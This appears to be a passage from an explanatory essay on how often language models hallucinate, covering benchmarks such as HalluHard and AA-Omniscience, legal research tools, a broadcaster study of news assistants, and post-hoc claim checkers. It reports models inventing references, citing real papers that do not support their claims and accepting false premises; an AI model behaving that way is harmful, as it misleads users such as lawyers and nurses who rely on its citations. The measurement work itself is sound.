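Benchmark designers keep making their tests harder because a test on which every model scores 99% can't rank them. This also keeps the published hallucination rates high. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could answer, Vectara moved to longer documents, and Kelly and colleagues looked for prompts that had already caused a failure. If models had improved as fast as the tests got harder, the published rates would have stayed level despite the progress.

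An easy test has the opposite problem, because it can miss rare errors. If a model answered 544 independent questions without a mistake, we could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about 0.55%. If each citation in a legal brief had a 0.5% chance of being invented, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one fake about 10% of the time. For this kind of work, a test needs many thousands of questions to show that a model is good enough.

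The clearest fall is in the share of answers that are wrong. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, about 44% of the answers Gemini 3 Pro gave in November 2025 were false, compared with about 39% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and about 26% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Each was among the most accurate models of its time, so the fall did not come from refusing to answer. Their hallucination rates fell less, from 88% to 86% and then 73%, so even the best-informed models still usually guessed when they lacked an answer.

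Gemini 4 Carbon guesses far less often than Fable. About 7% of the answers it gives on version 1.1 are wrong, compared with about 24% of Fable's. These are difficult questions, and a user who asks about better-known subjects will probably see fewer errors. But Carbon leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer, and someone who needs those answers will have to look them up or let the model look them up.

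## Does looking up sources stop the fabrication?

With web search, models can correctly answer nearly all the short factual questions that they often get wrong from memory. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about a fifth of the questions right without search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1% right with search. No model can score much higher, because about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong.

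This supports part of Marcus's case, since models fabricate much less when they can consult an external record. But the same network still has to read that record properly and report its contents to the user, and on harder questions models often fail to do this.

### From a question to a citation

Retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means fetching documents and having the model base its answer on them. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for the highest safe daily dose of a drug for a six-year-old.

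If the drug is familiar, the model may answer from memory without searching. If it does search, its query may leave out the child's age. The search engine then returns a ranked list of pages, which may include an old guideline but not the revised one.

A guideline can run to hundreds of pages, so a program usually selects a few passages for the model to read. Commonly, the program cuts the document into blocks, converts each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keeps the blocks whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A paragraph about adult doses may match the question's wording so well that the program selects it instead of the table of children's doses.

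The selected passages go into the prompt, and the network processes them like any other text. It can mistake a limit per dose for a limit per day, or rely on an association from its training instead of the passages. As it writes the answer one token at a time, it may add a remark about side effects that appears in none of the passages. It then cites a source, but the link may lead to a real guideline that never mentions the dose.

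If a nurse asks for a dose and the search finds only an outdated guideline, a model that reports it accurately gives the wrong dose but hasn't made anything up. If nobody has published the answer, search can't find it, and a model trained under scoring that rewards guesses may make one up.

### Asking for sources, then reading them

Fan and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL and two German institutes, wanted a test that would stay hard for models with search. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and a witness wants to testify that the mechanic said the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to say whether the court should admit the testimony.

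A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming. To save money, the researchers used 100 of the 250 questions in each of the other three fields and checked up to five claims per answer.

A checking program finds the cited source, downloads the full text if it can, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper to support saying that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper says that the right answers should not change over time. In programming, the program checks for invented software packages and commands, and a single one fails the whole response.

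| Failure rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. Most of the improvement came from research and medicine. Failure rates rose for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and for Opus in programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Many of the legal questions are about how a well-known rule applies to invented facts, so search may not help much with them. More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. At its highest reasoning setting, without search, it failed on 25.7% of the legal claims.

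The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Opus with search gave incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. This overstates the result, because a true claim also fails if the cited page doesn't support it, and the average mixes individual claims with whole programming responses. A true claim with the wrong source is still a problem for a lawyer who has to cite an authority, but it may do no harm to someone who only wants the fact.

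### Real papers that do not say so

On the research questions, search reduced invented or wrongly described references from 38.6% of Opus's claims to 7%. Unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The Decoder says unsupported content fell much less than reference errors did. That is true proportionally (65%, against 82%), but unsupported content fell more in percentage points.

The two kinds overlap, because a paper that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall failure rate separates them.

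| Research claims | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With search, GPT-5.2-thinking nearly stopped inventing papers, but almost half its claims still cited a real paper that didn't support them. These errors are harder to notice than an invented title because the link works and the paper is on the right subject.

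Some of these errors may occur because the models never saw the relevant page. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open directly from the search results. A model that has seen only a title and an abstract can name the paper correctly and then guess what its experiments found. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedia-like pages much more often, while GPT tended to cite research papers, and they think this probably explains the difference in their scores. If so, Opus did better partly because it used sources that were easier to read. Better access to PDFs should then reduce these errors without any change to the network, but the experiment didn't test this.

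In the fields that required citations, failure rates rose from turn to turn, and between 3% and 20% of the bad references in a first answer appeared again later. The model receives the whole conversation each time, so anything it invented earlier becomes part of the text it works from. In programming, failure rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### Half-known subjects

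Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment to see when models guess and when they abstain. They wrote 350 short questions, some about research papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by little-known artists in local galleries. Others used the same wording but asked about papers and artworks that the researchers had made up. The models hallucinated more often about the obscure real items than about the invented ones, where they were more likely to abstain.

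Their explanation is that an invented title leaves no trace in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves a little, so the model recognizes something and has some chance of guessing right. *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, HalluHard's website, calls this a "dangerous middle zone", in which the question seems answerable and the model fills in the most likely details. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have made the same mistake when it recognized Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with a paper he didn't write.

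This is still a hypothesis. Developers can easily produce made-up names in bulk, and training models to decline questions about them would give the same result. Either way, a test that uses only nonexistent animals and bookshops will make a model look more cautious than it is. The finding also suggests a weakness in systems that let the model decide when to search. A model that mistakes recognition for knowledge may not look up the subjects it most needs help with.

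### The same models on easier ground

Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult material, so their percentages don't describe ordinary use. FActScore, an older test, has a model write long factual answers and checks them claim by claim. It uses better-documented subjects and doesn't require each claim to match a cited source. Without search, GPT-5-thinking failed on 64.8% in Fan and colleagues' test, but OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 3.7% for it on FActScore. OpenAI also reports that search lowered even this rate to 1.0%, a reduction of nearly three-quarters.

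Another kind of test asks the model for something that isn't in a long document, to check whether it can report that the information is missing, as a database does when it returns "not found". Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* reported results in August 2026 for 204 questions about a figure that the document didn't contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 81.4% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent that could work in several steps, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

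So models can report that a document lacks an answer, and some do it very reliably. But the test supplies the document. In a web search, a model that doesn't find the answer also has to distinguish between a missing answer and a poor search.

### Lawyers and newsrooms

About 200 of the legal questions in Fan and colleagues' benchmark come from an earlier study. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested commercial research tools for lawyers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had connected language models to their own databases of cases and statutes, and some of the marketing promised citations free of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of more than 200 queries, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without such a database.

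Two of the tools had the same 17% rate, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the queries accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60%. When asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court case that legalized same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise and invented further details. Ginsburg had joined the majority, and the database can't have been missing such a famous case.

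These tools used models that are now well out of date, so the percentages are outdated too. The study still shows that a curated collection of real cases didn't stop the fabrication. The tools' failures also resemble those that Fan and colleagues found two years later, in particular citing real cases for claims those cases don't support.

News assistants have a different problem, because the right answer can change overnight. On Google's FACTS benchmark, models do better with web search than from memory. But Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that newsrooms deal with messier material and time pressure, and that Google designed the benchmark and its own model came first.

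In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. They judged about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Of all the answers, 31% had a serious problem with sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Some assistants named Francis as the current Pope weeks after his death.

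The 45% also covers missing context and opinion presented as fact, so it is not a hallucination rate. The 20% is closer to one, although it includes outdated facts that a model may have copied correctly from an old page. The journalists were less consistent than an automatic score would be, but they knew the stories, and their employers had published many of them. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because chatbots compete with them for readers.

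### Checking the answer afterwards

If a model misreads its sources, a developer can add a second step that checks the draft before the user sees it. The simplest check uses a structured database to confirm that each cited case or paper exists. It would have caught the invented titles in the *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list, and it can be almost perfectly reliable if the database is complete.

But checking references against a database can't catch the more common error, which is misreporting what a real paper found. On Fan and colleagues' research questions, 29.6% of the claims made by Opus with search failed. Removing every claim with a bad reference would cut that by only 7 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-thinking, it would cut 6.4 points from a failure rate of 52.6%. To catch the rest, the database would need a record of what each paper found, and a person or program would have to read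 the papers to create it.

A second language model can read the sources and check claims against them. Fan and colleagues built a checker that uses GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and compared it with two postgraduates who marked about 120 claims by hand. The checker agreed with the humans 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. When GPT-5-mini had to write answers from memory, its failure rate averaged 75.9%. Judging one claim against a page seems to be much easier for it than writing a sourced answer, as Kalai and colleagues' comparison of the two tasks would suggest.

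Suppose a draft has 100 claims, 30 of them unsupported, and the checker is right 88% of the time on good and bad claims alike. It removes about 26 of the bad claims and about 8 of the 70 good ones. Of the 65 that remain, between 3 and 4 are unsupported, or about 5.5%. That is a large improvement on 30%, though still too high for a court filing. (Real checkers may do better on one kind of claim than on the other, and 120 claims from ten answers are a small sample.)

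Vectara, the company behind the document-summary ranking, has had trouble with its own checker. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the limitations of existing detectors and a replacement called FaithJudge, a language model that sees examples of hallucinations marked by people before it judges a new answer. The examples substantially improved its judgements. Developers need to know how often the checker is wrong to estimate how often the finished system will be wrong.

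Checking also takes time. For a single claim, Fan and colleagues' program may search up to five times and open several documents at each step. The postgraduates needed around ten hours for their 120 claims, or about five minutes each, because they had to understand the papers first. Few chatbot users will spend that long on a claim. A citation lets readers check an answer, but most will probably take the link itself as evidence.

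### Does a model with a search engine count?

Marcus wrote that models would have no need to hallucinate if they had reliable access to the relevant databases, but the legal tools of 2024 had those databases and still hallucinated. He could reply that their access wasn't reliable, since a model that ignores or misreads a record hasn't consulted it. That is a fair reading, but it means the problem is how the model uses records rather than whether it has them. His second explanation, that models don't check what they write, fits these results better.

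He is still partly right. Search helped most where the network's memory was weakest, and training on old text could not have told a chatbot who became Pope last month. For facts like these, a system needs a record outside the network. The results give less support to DeLong's claim that a system without a world model will always hallucinate. The documents that helped Opus were ordinary web pages written for people, not an explicit knowledge representation, and the network that used them was still predicting tokens.

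The error rate is the same whether a model with a search engine counts as a language model or as a hybrid like Stockfish, though the label affects who wins the argument. It is more useful to ask whether the remaining errors come from the part that critics want to replace.

Looking up sources doesn't stop all fabrication, because a language model can still misreport the right page when it is in the prompt. A conventional program that copies "Los Angeles" from the birthplace column of a database can't make that mistake, because it doesn't rephrase anything. But it can answer only the questions that the database has a column for, and there is no column for whether a mechanic's remark about visiting his mother is admissible in court. To answer that, a system has to find the rule on hearsay, see which exception might apply and explain the result in its own words, and each step can introduce a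 claim that isn't in its sources.
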